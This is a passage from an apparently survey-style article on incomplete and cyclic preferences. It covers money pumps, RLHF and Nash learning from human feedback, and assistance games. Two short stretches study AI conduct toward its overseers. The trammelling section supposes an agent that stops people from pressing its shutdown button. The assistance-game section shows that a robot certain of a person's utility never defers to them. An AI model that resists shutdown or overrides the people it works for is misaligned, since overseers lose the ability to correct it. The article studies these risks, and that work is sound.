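|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

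John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either. If they have a mushroom pizza, John vetoes a swap for anchovy, and if they have anchovy, David vetoes a swap for pepperoni. They therefore can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, which is the same problem as in the second pump. Wentworth and Lorell's solution is for John to give up his veto in exchange for David giving up his. The committee then ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, which fills the gaps.

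Whether this deal benefits them both depends on how often each offer comes up. Suppose that on a quarter of evenings they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, and on the other evenings they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni. Without a deal, John's average utility is 1.25 and David's is 2.5. If both always give up their vetoes, John's average rises to 2.5 but David's falls to 2.25.

Wentworth and Lorell fix this with a lottery. Suppose John gives up his veto for certain, and David has a one in three chance of giving up his. They then expect to eat anchovy as often as before, and to eat pepperoni instead of mushroom on a quarter of evenings. John's expected average rises to 1.5 and David's to 2.75.

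The deal produces a gain only in expectation. Two times out of three, David keeps his veto and they eat anchovy every evening, which leaves John with an average of 1, less than he would get without the deal. When they have mushroom and can swap it for anchovy and then for pepperoni, the deal gets them to pepperoni only a third of the time, though they could get there every time by planning both swaps together.

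Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge other weaknesses. John and David must agree about which offers are likely. They must also look ahead when they make the deal but not when they trade, although Wentworth and Lorell note that this would make sense if a designer or a training process shaped the preferences beforehand. Circumstances may also change, in which case the committee would do better to commit to a policy than to a fixed ranking.

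This argument shows that it is wasteful for an agent to refuse every swap for something it does not prefer to what it has. But it does not show that the agent must fill the gaps in its preferences, because the agent could avoid the waste by changing its rule for choosing.

### Petersen's rule for choosing between plans

Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) sets out such a rule and proves that it prevents these losses. The rule, called Dynamic Strong Maximality, compares whole plans and not single swaps. At each point, the agent may follow a plan if it passes two tests:

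- The agent prefers no other remaining plan to it, and it is not exactly as good as a plan that fails this test.
- No plan that passed the first test earlier was better.

The first test is a slightly stricter version of maximality, and the second is close to Thornley's policy. In the first pump, the agent can end up with A or B but not A−, and in the second it can end up with B or A+ but not A. Resolute choice gives the same results, but here the agent never has to act against a preference, because the second test only decides between plans that have passed the first.

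Petersen proves that if the agent knows all the offers in advance, the outcomes it can reach are exactly those that would pass the first test at the start, so it never ends up with something worse than it could have had. A similar result holds when chance events affect the outcome, as long as the agent's preferences stay the same. The agent will still accept its original plan as events unfold, and any later plan it accepts is one it would have accepted at the start. If the agent simply re-examines its plans at each step, this proof also requires that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. The condition isn't needed if the agent uses backward induction with the rule.

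These results require preferences to be free of cycles, which is a weaker condition than full transitivity. The agent must never rank x at least as high as y, y at least as high as z, and so on back to x, if any of those rankings is strict. The economist Kotaro Suzumura introduced this condition in 1976. It holds exactly when the agent could fill all its gaps without contradicting any ranking it already has. Petersen's results therefore show that an agent can avoid sure loss without filling its gaps, as long as it could fill them consistently.

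### How past choices narrow later ones

An agent that lets earlier offers affect its choices might gradually come to choose as if it had no gaps, even if its underlying preferences don't change. Researchers call this trammelling. It matters most for proposals such as Thornley's, which rely on gaps to make AI systems willing to be shut down.

Petersen and Eric Chen argue that trammelling does not occur if the agent knows all the possible offers in advance. They compare the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that has no preference between hay and water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will eat the hay, but it was free to choose the water when it set out.

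Wentworth objects that this only moves the trammelling to the start, because the agent picks one of the permitted plans and from then on behaves as if its preferences were complete. If it picks a plan in which nobody presses its shutdown button, it might then stop anyone from pressing it. Petersen agrees that having several permitted plans isn't enough to make an agent safe to shut down, and says that Thornley's proposal adds other conditions for this reason.

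Wentworth's point is hard to dispute when a committee can randomise freely between plans. As with acts f and g, any plan that is not dominated then maximises some weighted average of the members' utilities. Someone who sees the committee carry out only one plan therefore can't distinguish it from a single utility maximiser. The gaps in its preferences would show only if it faced the same offers again and chose a plan that maximises a different weighted average.

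Trammelling can also occur when an offer is unexpected. Suppose a traveller chooses the plane over a discounted train, then unexpectedly gets the chance to swap the plane ticket for a full-price train ticket. They have no preference between the plane and the full-price train, but the full-price train is worse than the discounted one they turned down, so they must keep the plane ticket. An observer might conclude that they prefer the plane to the full-price train.

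Petersen proves that this kind of trammelling has a limit if the options fall into separate classes, where the agent can compare any two options in the same class but no two from different classes. The agent then always remains free to choose between the best options of each class. For example, an agent that ranks train tickets by price and plane tickets by price, but can't rank any train ticket against any plane ticket, will always remain free to choose between the cheapest of each.

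This limit applies only to global gaps, which no improvement can close. Suppose a traveller can't compare the plane with the full-price train, but would take a free train ticket over either. The free ticket is comparable to both, so the options don't fall into separate classes. Most human gaps are probably local in this way, so an assistant that copied them would not have this guarantee.

A system that made many choices could also build up a long list of options it must refuse. If it once turned down an unusually cheap train for a plane, it might later have to turn down every ordinary train when the alternative was a plane. A designer could avoid this by clearing the record after each task, but a dealer who knew the record was cleared could spread a money pump over two tasks.

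## Learning from human comparisons that form cycles

An AI system can learn a preference cycle from the people who train it even if none of them has one. To teach language models which answers people prefer, developers collect comparisons from many people and usually pool them as if one person had made them all. The pooled choices can form a cycle, as the majorities did among the three flats. A reward model that gives each answer a single score can't represent a cycle, so its scores can't match every preference in it.

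### From comparisons to a reward model

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a language model to predict text and to imitate good answers. They then use the Bradley–Terry formula to fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to raise the scores the reward model gives the language model's answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

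The Bradley–Terry formula rarely matches people's choices exactly. But if there is unlimited data and each answer can have any score, the fitted scores still rank answers by their average win rate, which is how often people prefer an answer to one drawn at random from those in the comparisons. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe this result in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* and trace it to work by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo in 1929.

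The fit is best when each answer's predicted average win rate equals its observed average. The formula always predicts a higher average for an answer with a higher score, so answers with higher observed averages get higher scores.

### Three answers in a cycle

Suppose people compare each pair of three answers, A, B and C, the same number of times. A beats B 90 per cent of the time, B beats C 60 per cent, and C beats A 60 per cent.

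| Answer | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|
| A | (90 + 40)/2 = 65% | 0.42 |
| C | (60 + 40)/2 = 50% | 0 |
| B | (10 + 60)/2 = 35% | −0.42 |

With these scores, the formula predicts that A beats B 70 per cent of the time, A beats C 60 per cent, and C beats B 60 per cent. The predicted averages are correct, at 65 per cent for A, 50 for C and 35 for B. But all three individual predictions are wrong, and two of them have the wrong winner.

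A language model that maximises this reward always gives A, although 60 per cent of people choose C over A. The penalty for diverging from the starting model makes A much less frequent only if the penalty is large. If the starting model gives the three answers equal probability and the penalty has a weight of 0.1, the trained model still gives A about 98 per cent of the time.

A Nash policy is a way of answering, possibly randomised, that people choose over any rival at least half the time. Here it gives A with probability 1/6, B with probability 1/6 and C with probability 4/6. Its win rates are:

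- against A: (1 × 50 + 1 × 10 + 4 × 60)/6 = 50 per cent
- against B: (1 × 90 + 1 × 50 + 4 × 40)/6 = 50 per cent
- against C: (1 × 40 + 1 × 60 + 4 × 50)/6 = 50 per cent

This policy ties with each answer, and so with every mixture of them. Any other policy loses to at least one of the three answers. C gets most of the probability because it beats A, and A's win over B is the largest in the cycle.

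A single group of people with consistent rankings could not have produced these percentages if everyone compared every pair. Someone with a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three majorities, so the three figures would add up to at most 200 per cent, but they add up to 210. Either different people compared different pairs, or at least a tenth of the people made cyclic choices.

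People whose individual rankings are consistent can together produce a very similar case. If 40 per cent rank the answers A, B, C, 20 per cent rank them B, C, A, and 40 per cent rank them C, A, B, then A beats B 80 per cent of the time, while B still beats C, and C still beats A, 60 per cent of the time. The reward model still ranks A first, then C, then B. The Nash policy gives C a probability of 3/5 and A and B 1/5 each.

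### How the choice of comparisons changes the scores

The reward model's ranking also depends on how often people compare each pair of answers. Suppose the language model writes A and C three times as often as B, and developers draw pairs from what it writes. People then compare A with C three times as often as they compare either with B, and the fitted scores put C first, even though people's preferences haven't changed. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) prove that whenever the Bradley–Terry formula can't match people's preferences exactly, the fitted scores depend on how often each answer appears in the data.

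Paraphrases have the same effect. If the data contain three versions of A, three of C and only one of B, the scores again favour C. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many similar answers in the data, though the developer must then choose how to measure similarity.

Some developers take a majority vote on each pair and fit the reward model to the winners. In the example, this discards the difference between 90 and 60 per cent. Each answer then has one win and one loss, so all three get the same score.

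A real reward model can't score each answer independently, because it computes all its scores from the same parameters. Halpern and colleagues report that when a model scores answers by adding up weighted features, it sometimes scores one answer above another that every person prefers, because the weights that best fit all the other comparisons get this one wrong. This failure comes from the limited form of the model, and it can happen even when the comparisons contain no cycle.

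### Nash learning, step by step

Munos and colleagues proposed training a language model towards a Nash policy directly. Their method has four parts:

1. **A pairwise preference model.** This is a language model that reads a request and two answers, and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person would prefer the first answer. It doesn't have to give either answer a score of its own, so its estimates can form a cycle.
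2. **A two-player game.** One player chooses a policy and the other chooses a rival policy. The first player's payoff is the probability that a person prefers its answer to the rival's. Neither player has an advantage, so some policy wins at least half the time against every rival, for the same reason that a maximal lottery always exists.
3. **A penalty for leaving the starting model.** Both players pay it. It keeps them close to the kinds of answers on which developers trained the preference model, and it ensures that the game has only one equilibrium.
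4. **Self-play.** The language model writes an answer, an opponent derived from the same model writes another, and the preference model compares them. Training makes winning answers more likely and losing answers less likely.

The example shows how self-play differs from maximising a fixed reward. If the language model starts by giving A, B and C equally often, their win rates against its own answers (counting a tie as half a win) are 60, 40 and 50 per cent. Training therefore favours A at first, as the reward model does. But once the language model gives A most of the time, C has the highest win rate, so training begins to favour C, whereas a reward model's scores would have stayed the same.

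If the opponent is always the latest version of the language model, training may circle around the equilibrium without settling. Munos and colleagues therefore use an opponent that blends the latest version with the starting model. They prove that their algorithm, Nash-MD, converges to the equilibrium of the game with the penalty. The proof covers a simplified setting in which the algorithm stores a separate probability for each answer, which no language model does.

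Munos and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, using 92,820 human comparisons. The pairwise model predicted about 78 per cent of people's choices in a test set, compared with 76 per cent for a reward model of the same size. When PaLM 2, a large language model, judged the finished systems, the best Nash-MD version beat the RLHF version in 60 per cent of comparisons, but plain self-play beat it in only 49 per cent. They did not claim that these results showed Nash learning to be better, since the two methods relied on different learned models.

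The two objectives can disagree even when the Bradley–Terry formula is exactly right. In another of their examples, three answers have scores of 0, 2.20 and 0.69. Suppose the language model can give the second answer only if it gives the first twice as often, as a strong pull towards the starting model might require. Mixing them in that proportion gives an average score of 0.73, above the third answer's 0.69, but people prefer the third answer to the mixture 50.5 per cent of the time. The mixture has the higher average because averaging scores gives extra credit for winning by a lot, while the win rate counts only how often an answer wins.

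### Giving each answer a position as well as a score

A pairwise model is slow when there are many answers to compare. Ranking 64 answers takes 64 runs of a reward model but 2,016 runs of a pairwise model, one for each pair. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) introduced general preference models, which avoid most of these runs by processing each answer once to produce a list of numbers. A simple formula then turns any two lists into a score for the pair. Swapping the answers reverses the score's sign, as in Fishburn's theory.

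In the simplest version, each answer is a point on a circle and beats every answer less than half a turn clockwise from it. Three evenly spaced points form a cycle like rock, paper, scissors. But no fourth point can beat all three, because three evenly spaced points don't fit within half a circle. This is a serious limitation, since one answer may be plainly better than three others that form a cycle.

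Longer lists of numbers can represent this case. But Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that for lists of any fixed length, there is some cycle that leaves no room for an answer that beats all its members. Their solution is to give each answer an ordinary score as well:

score for the pair (x, y) = r(x) − r(y) + c(x, y)

Here r is the transitive part, as in a reward model, and c is a cyclic part that works like a general preference model. An answer with a high enough r beats every answer in the cycle.

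We can split the three-answer example into scores and a cyclic part by hand. People choose A over B 90 per cent of the time, so the natural logarithm of the odds is 2.20. They choose B over C and C over A 60 per cent of the time, which gives 0.41 for each. If the choices came from scores alone, these three values would add up to zero. They add up to about 3, so the cyclic part contributes 1 to each. The remainders fit scores of 0.6 for A, 0 for C and −0.6 for B. The scores put A ahead of C by 0.6, but the cyclic part shifts the comparison towards C by 1, so C wins by about 0.4.

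Huang and colleagues train the language model by self-play, relying mainly on the transitive part at first and adding the cyclic part later. With a small preference model, their approach scored 1.23 per cent higher than earlier ones on RewardBench 2, a test of how well such models judge answers. It did especially well on ties, which are evidence that preferences aren't strict but provide little evidence about cycles. After an adjustment for length, a language model trained this way won 44.75 per cent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with a reference model's.

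### Direct Nash Optimization

*Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) aims to reach a Nash policy with simpler training. In its theoretical form, the reward for an answer is its win rate against the language model's current answers, recalculated each round. The average of the models from all rounds converges to a Nash policy. The practical form replaces these win rates with ratings from a stronger language model. In the paper, this gave a 7-billion-parameter model a 33 per cent win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0. GPT-4 Turbo had also supplied the ratings and example answers.

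Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, report what they believe is the first independent re-implementation of the practical form. In each of three rounds, the language model being trained wrote five answers to each request. GPT-4o rated these and an answer of its own from 0 to 6. Tsai and colleagues kept pairs in which one answer scored at least 5 and the other usually at least 2 points less, then trained the language model to favour the higher-rated answer in each pair. They used two models and measured win rates against GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length:

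| | Before training | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.7% | 45.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 6.8% | 18.4% |

The trained Llama model scored higher than Llama 3.1 70B, which has nearly nine times as many parameters and scored 41.4 per cent. It also scored higher than the 37.0 per cent achieved by a version trained on a fixed set of comparisons with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO assumes Bradley–Terry scores but does not fit a separate reward model.

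These gains call for caution, partly because GPT-4o was the teacher, the opponent and the judge, and AI judges tend to favour models that learned from them. When Llama 3.1 70B supplied the ratings instead, the 8B model kept 62 per cent of its gain, so GPT-4o's ratings did not produce all of it. The trained models also wrote much longer answers. Mistral's average rose from 1,375 characters to 7,506, and adjusting for length may not fully remove the advantage of longer answers. Tsai and colleagues ran each experiment only once, in 2024, on models that are now well behind the best.

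More importantly, this experiment can't show a benefit from handling cycles. GPT-4o gave each answer a single rating, and the training pairs for each request came from those ratings. The pairs for a request therefore never formed a cycle, so the gains must have come from something else, such as fresh answers in each round or the teacher's examples. Scores were 6 to 10 points lower in versions that left out the teacher's examples, left out pairs from earlier rounds, or used only the pairs in which the teacher's answer won.

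### Do the gains survive against a well-tuned reward model?

Tsai and colleagues did not compare their method with the full standard procedure of fitting a reward model and then using reinforcement learning. They found that tuning matters a great deal. Changing only the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model, shifted win rates against an older version of GPT-4 by 5 to 10 points. They also tried SPPO, another method based on the same game, which scored slightly below the untrained Llama model. They had tuned SPPO only lightly and drew no conclusion from the result. A comparison with an equally lightly tuned reward model would also be unfair.

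Tsai and colleagues also cite a result of 44.7 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0's public leaderboard for a similar Llama model trained with SimPO, a method that assumes one score per answer. Huang and colleagues report almost the same figure, 44.75 per cent, for their method with a cyclic part. The two figures may come from different starting models and set-ups, so they don't show that the methods are equally good. But SimPO reached its result without representing cycles, so a high score on this benchmark is not evidence that a method needs to represent them.

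Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026) applied the approach to image generators in *Towards General Preference Alignment*. They trained two versions of Stable Diffusion by self-play on Pick-a-Pic, a large collection of people's choices between images, and their method did better than earlier ones that learn from preferences. Here again, self-play supplies new images to compare as training proceeds, which could help even if people's choices contained no cycles.

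The best test would give both methods the same starting model, human comparisons and amount of tuning, and have people judge the final results. The reward model should also get new comparisons in each round, so that any remaining difference between the methods comes from the ability to represent cycles.

### How common are cycles in human feedback?

The case for Nash learning depends mainly on evidence that cycles are possible. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that assuming each answer has a score simplifies the mathematics but requires preferences to be transitive, which people's feedback may not be. Munos and colleagues cite Tversky's experiments and give an example in which three people, each with consistent preferences, together produce a cycle. None of this shows how often cycles occur when people compare a language model's answers.

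*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* reports tests on sets of 216 to 363 cyclic examples that the researchers constructed from UltraFeedback, a collection in which GPT-4 had rated answers for honesty, helpfulness and other qualities. They varied the quality used across comparisons, so that A might beat B on honesty, B beat C on helpfulness, and C beat A on honesty. These sets test whether a model can learn a cycle, but they don't show whether people's overall choices contain any.

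If a large number of people each rank three answers at random, their majority preferences form a cycle about 9 per cent of the time. As the number of answers grows, the chance that no answer beats all the others approaches 100 per cent, and a language model can write an enormous number of answers. But people's rankings are far from random. Most people prefer a correct answer to a wrong one, and this kind of agreement makes cycles much rarer.

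Ordinary feedback data can't show whether human comparisons form cycles, because developers often collect only one comparison for each request. Finding a cycle among three answers requires many comparisons of each of the three pairs. With 100 ratings for a pair, a 60 per cent majority is only about two standard errors from an even split. If AI judges make the comparisons, a cycle may also come from the judge. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) examines intransitive choices by language models used as judges.

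Indirect evidence suggests that cycles have a small effect on average. Pairwise models can represent any cycle in their data, but one predicted people's choices between summaries only about 2 percentage points better than a reward model did. Some of that advantage may come from the pairwise model reading both summaries together. Cycles could still have a larger effect on a few requests, perhaps about politics or personal advice, where people disagree more.

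### A majority or a compromise

A Nash policy differs from a reward-maximising one even when there is no cycle. In voting theory, ranking options by their average win rate is called the Borda rule, while a Nash policy, before any penalty for leaving the starting model, is a maximal lottery. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) draws the same two connections. Choosing between the two training methods therefore partly means choosing between two voting rules.

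Suppose 51 per cent of people rank three answers X, Y, Z, and 49 per cent rank them Y, Z, X. X beats each of the others with 51 per cent of the vote, so the Nash policy always gives X. But Y has the highest average win rate, at 74.5 per cent, because everyone prefers it to Z, so a reward-maximising model always gives Y. Many people would call Y the better answer, since everyone ranks it first or second, while nearly half rank X last.

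The objection to Y is that it wins only because Z is on the list. Without Z, X beats Y by 51 per cent to 49, and the reward model ranks X first. Z is nobody's first choice, so it seems odd that including it should change the winner. A defender of the Borda rule can reply that where people rank Z is evidence of how strongly they prefer X or Y. The people who put Z between Y and X may well care more about avoiding X than the others care about getting it. But this depends on Z being a reasonable measure of strength of preference, and Z may be on the list only because a language model happened to write it.

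Halpern and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for the Nash policy, taken from Gölz and colleagues. Suppose each person gives each answer a value between 0 and 1, and chooses between two answers by the Bradley–Terry formula after multiplying the difference in value by a number η. The larger η is, the more reliably people choose the answer they value more. When η is large, always giving the answer with the highest average win rate provides, in the worst case, at most about 1/η of the best possible average value, while the Nash policy always provides at least about 2/η. No method can guarantee more if each person supplies only one comparison.

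This guarantee concerns the worst case and doesn't imply that the Nash policy does better on typical requests. It also shows that even the best method may provide only a small fraction of the possible value, because a choice between two answers doesn't show how strongly the person prefers one to the other. Halpern and colleagues describe results in which asking each person for two comparisons instead of one reveals much more about how preferences vary across the population.

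### Are randomised answers acceptable?

When preferences form a cycle, a policy that always gives the same answer has to break the cycle arbitrarily. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) simulated a population with cyclic preferences among three colours. A model trained towards a maximal lottery named each colour about a third of the time, while a model trained by RLHF always named the same one.

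Randomising also makes a policy less sensitive to small changes in who gives feedback. Munos and colleagues imagine three groups, each with one firm preference. The first prefers answer 2 to answer 1, the second prefers 1 to 3, and the third prefers 3 to 2. Each group splits evenly on the other pairs. If the groups make up 32, 34 and 34 per cent of the population, a reward-maximising model always gives answer 1. If they make up 34, 33 and 33 per cent, it always gives answer 2. In both cases, the Nash policy gives each answer between 32 and 34 per cent of the time.

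But each user sees only one answer. In the example with A, B and C, one user in six gets B, although 90 per cent of people would prefer A. Language models already choose their words partly at random, and few people object when two users get the same advice in different words. Giving them opposite advice about a medical treatment at random is harder to defend. For such questions, a fixed answer that explains the disagreement may be better than a lottery, even if it would narrowly lose some comparisons.

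A Nash policy does not generally represent minorities either. If 51 per cent of people prefer one answer to every other, the policy always gives that answer. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* proposes policies that reflect each group's share of the population instead. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (Cai and Zheng, 2026) suggests showing each user several answers and letting them choose. It proves that a model giving k answers can guarantee a probability of k/(k + 1) that a random user likes at least one of them as much as any rival's single answer, and that no method can guarantee more. This probability is 67 per cent with two answers and 80 per cent with four.

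Drawing several answers from a Nash policy doesn't achieve this, because the draws may all be the same. Cai and Zheng show that this method sometimes can't guarantee much more than 50 per cent, however many answers the user sees. They solve this by training the model in a game with k + 1 players, where each player tries to produce an answer that people prefer to all the others. This rewards a model for pleasing people who are dissatisfied with the other players' answers.

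### When the preference model is wrong

Nash learning replaces the reward model with a preference model, which can also make mistakes. Suppose a language model produces a fourth answer, D, that is confident nonsense. People would almost never choose it, but the preference model wrongly estimates that it beats each of A, B and C 55 per cent of the time. The Nash policy for these estimates gives D every time. Self-play makes such errors more likely to matter, because training keeps searching for answers that the preference model predicts will win.

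In *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026) limit how much errors in the preference model can affect the result. Without changing the language model, their method draws several answers from it, runs the preference model on each pair, and computes a Nash policy for that small set. They prove that the result's shortfall from a true Nash policy is at most proportional to the preference model's typical error multiplied by a measure of how poorly the language model covers the possible answers. They also construct cases in which no method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor.

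The guarantee is weak when useful answers are rare. If the starting model gives some answer with probability 1 in 1,000, the coverage measure is at least 1,000. The guarantee is then informative only if the preference model's typical error is below about 0.03 percentage points. In practice the method did much better than this worst case. On three datasets it clearly improved on the starting model, and on summaries it matched a model that developers had trained further.

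One way to find errors is to train several preference models on the same data and look for comparisons where they disagree. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, train two language models to search for such comparisons. One writes an answer that should be easy to judge, and the other writes a rival answer that makes the preference models disagree as much as possible. In small experiments with simulated preferences, this search found more comparisons that the preference models got backwards. Developers could ask people to check these. The search can miss errors that all the preference models share, as might happen with D if the training data contained nothing like it.

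### The case for keeping one score

A reward model is often a good approximation, because for many requests people largely agree on which answer is better. If 95 per cent of people prefer a correct answer to a wrong one, and a similar share prefer a clear explanation to a confusing one, the model's scores can fit their choices closely. Halpern and colleagues note that standard methods have worked well on such tasks. When one answer beats all the others and also has the highest average win rate, maximising reward and playing a Nash policy lead to the same answer.

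Scores are also easier to work with. A developer can sort thousands of answers by score, check whether the average is rising during training, and add a separate reward for code that passes its tests. A preference model gives only win rates against particular opponents. A language model that wins 50 per cent of the time against its latest version could be getting better, getting worse or cycling, so the developer has to keep some earlier versions for comparison.

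A developer can use different methods for different requests. To choose between them, they could collect all three comparisons for a sample of requests and check whether the scores predict the majorities. A reward model loses little when the predictions are right. They are wrong in the three-answer example, where the scores predict that 60 per cent of people prefer A to C but a direct comparison would show that 60 per cent prefer C. In such cases, the developer can look at what people disagree about before deciding whether to randomise, offer several answers or choose a compromise.

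## Serving people who cannot rank their options

Human comparisons can mislead a learner even when they all come from one person and contain no cycle. Suppose a labeller must pick the better of two answers to a medical question. Answer A is more thorough, answer B is easier to follow, and she has a preferential gap between them. The form doesn't let her report the gap, so she picks A, though she might pick B a month later.

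Benavoli and colleagues show that if a learner wrongly assumes that a person's preferences are complete, she will look like someone who makes mistakes. In their model, she has two utility functions, here one for thoroughness and one for clarity. When she has to choose, she uses a weighted average of the two, with a weight that varies slightly each time. Suppose A is 4 points ahead of B on thoroughness and 3 points behind on clarity. She picks A whenever the weight on thoroughness is above 3/7. If that weight is normally distributed with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, she picks A about 76 per cent of the time.

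Suppose a third answer, C, is half a point ahead of B on both qualities. With equal weights, C leads B by as much as A does, but she picks C every time because C scores higher under any weighting. She wavers only when her two utility functions rank the answers differently. A learner with a single utility function can't represent that difference, so it has to treat her wavering as error.

### Acting for someone or letting them decide

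This mistake matters when a system has to choose between acting for a person and leaving the decision to them. Benavoli and colleagues study that choice in an assistance game, a model they take from Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which a robot tries to maximise a person's utility without knowing what it is. The game has four steps:

1. The person knows their own utility function. The robot has only a probability distribution over the functions they might have.
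2. The person sends a message, which is a list of their choices between pairs of acts. The robot uses it to update its distribution.
3. The robot compares the status quo with a new act. It can carry out the new act, do nothing, or defer to the person.
4. If the robot defers, the person either lets it carry out the new act or switches it off, which preserves the status quo.

In customer service, for example, the status quo might be to refund a customer immediately, and the new act might be to ask for the product back first. Suppose the robot is certain that the new act is worth 1 point more to the person. If the person would choose wrongly 10 per cent of the time, letting them choose gains only 0.9 points on average, so the robot takes the new act without asking them.

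Now suppose the robot thinks the new act has a 60 per cent chance of gaining 3 points and a 40 per cent chance of losing 2. Acting still gains 1 point on average, but deferring to the same person gains 1.54, because the person usually stops the robot when the act would be a mistake. The robot would stop deferring only if the person chose wrongly more than about 31 per cent of the time.

Benavoli and colleagues prove the general pattern:

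| | Robot is certain | Robot is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Person never errs | Deferring is as good as the best alternative | Deferring is always optimal |
| Person sometimes errs | Deferring is never optimal | It depends on the error rate and the uncertainty |

A robot that is certain of a person's utility and models the person as error-prone never defers to them. Forced choices make a person with incomplete preferences look error-prone. A neural network that produces a single best estimate of the person's utility, with no measure of uncertainty, behaves the same way even if the estimate is wrong. In 1,000 simulated games with 30 noisy preferences each, a robot with only such an estimate never deferred.

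If the person can report when they cannot rank two options, they no longer look error-prone to the robot. The robot then learns two utility functions. If the person makes no mistakes, no alternative to deferring to them is better under both functions.

### How far the result reaches

Forced choice can make gaps in the labeller's ranking look like either errors or preferences. Her weight stays close to a fixed average, so she is much like someone who applies a complete ranking with some noise. If her weight were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, she would pick A 57 per cent of the time. If she settled every gap by picking the longer answer, she would look perfectly consistent, and the learner would infer a firm preference for length.

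Forced choice alone does not stop a robot from deferring. The robot must also be certain, and one that tracks its uncertainty may still defer to someone it considers error-prone.

The guarantee for people who can report gaps is weaker than it sounds, because when neither the new act nor the status quo is better under both utility functions, neither deferring nor acting is worse than the other. Benavoli and colleagues say that the robot then remains undecided and takes no action. That is a sensible default, but the theorem doesn't require it.

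The game also has no penalty for asking. If each question carried a penalty, a robot that is certain wouldn't defer even to someone who never errs. The uncertain robot in the example would stop deferring once the penalty exceeded 0.54 points. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people who want to keep supervising a system should not penalise it for asking.

Finally, the robot and the person must agree about the facts. If the robot thinks a customer is lying but the employee believes the customer, the robot may misread why the employee grants a refund. Benavoli and colleagues accept that their guarantees fail when beliefs differ and leave the problem to future work.

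### Adding "cannot compare" to the form

The obvious remedy is to give labellers more options, but the added options may still not fit someone who cannot rank two answers. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a check in which annotators could choose A, B, "Tie" or "Both bad / cannot judge". Neither of the extra labels fits the labeller with the two medical answers, because she doesn't think the answers are equally good, as a tie would imply, and she has no trouble judging them.

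Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, doubts that an "incommensurable" label would work, because most people can't reliably distinguish incommensurability from indifference or uncertainty, and a small group of trained experts would not represent the public. *SoliReward* (2025), which trains reward models for generated video, notes a difficulty even with ties: forcing a choice between similar videos adds noise, but it is hard to set a standard for how similar they must be to count as tied.

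Labellers would not need to understand these distinctions if developers used the small-improvement test. A labeller who calls A and B tied would then compare B with a slightly better version of A. The test adds a comparison for each tie, and someone has to write the improved answer.

Repeated comparisons show how unstable weak preferences can be. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people judge the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart. They favoured the same answer again 73.9 per cent of the time if they had first called it "much better", but only 58.6 per cent of the time if they had called it "slightly better". Not all the other judgements were reversals, because people could also choose "about the same". The paper tested its models only on the "much better" pairs.

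Developers often discard pairs of answers that are close in quality. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the developers of Llama 3 dropped pairs of similar answers, and that the developers of Qwen2 kept only the best and worst of several. Chen and colleagues also found a reason to leave close pairs out. When they added them to the training data for direct preference optimization (DPO), the trained models' translations and summaries got worse.

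The damage disappeared when Chen and colleagues labelled those pairs as ties and replaced the Bradley–Terry formula with one that allows for ties. They tried two such formulas. One, by P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper, assumes that a judge declares a tie when the difference they perceive is below a threshold. With the setting Chen and colleagues used, answers with equal scores tie half the time. If Bradley–Terry would give the better answer a 90 per cent chance of winning, the Rao–Kupper formula gives it a 75 per cent chance, with a 21 per cent chance of a tie and a 4 per cent chance of losing.

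This is a noisy version of Luce's threshold for sweetened coffee, and it has the same limitation. Each tie in the data pulls the two scores together, so the model will predict a clear winner once either answer improves enough, and that prediction is wrong if the gap is wide. The ties in these experiments also came from automatic scores, so they don't show what happens when people report gaps.

*PLC-DPO* (2026) tests a method that estimates whether each label is correct, reversed or really a tie. As the researchers added more ties to the training data, the method's lead over standard DPO grew from 8.3 to 18.5 points. They also applied it to MultiPref, a collection of human judgements. Annotators were unanimous on 4,413 pairs, divided on 4,774, and mostly in favour of a tie on 1,274. On average, the method estimated the probability of a tie at 8.1 per cent for the unanimous pairs, 9.0 per cent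 for the divided ones and 10.0 per cent for the ties. These estimates rise in the expected order, but the differences are too small to identify which pairs people can't rank.

Developers who keep forcing people to choose may not notice the harm. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that randomly reversing 10 per cent of the labels, which is equivalent to replacing a fifth of them with coin tosses, reduced a reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing half the labels left no information about preferences, yet the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 to 0.39. When people can't rank the answers, a reward model trained on their forced choices may therefore give longer answers higher scores.

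### Learning which options a person would accept

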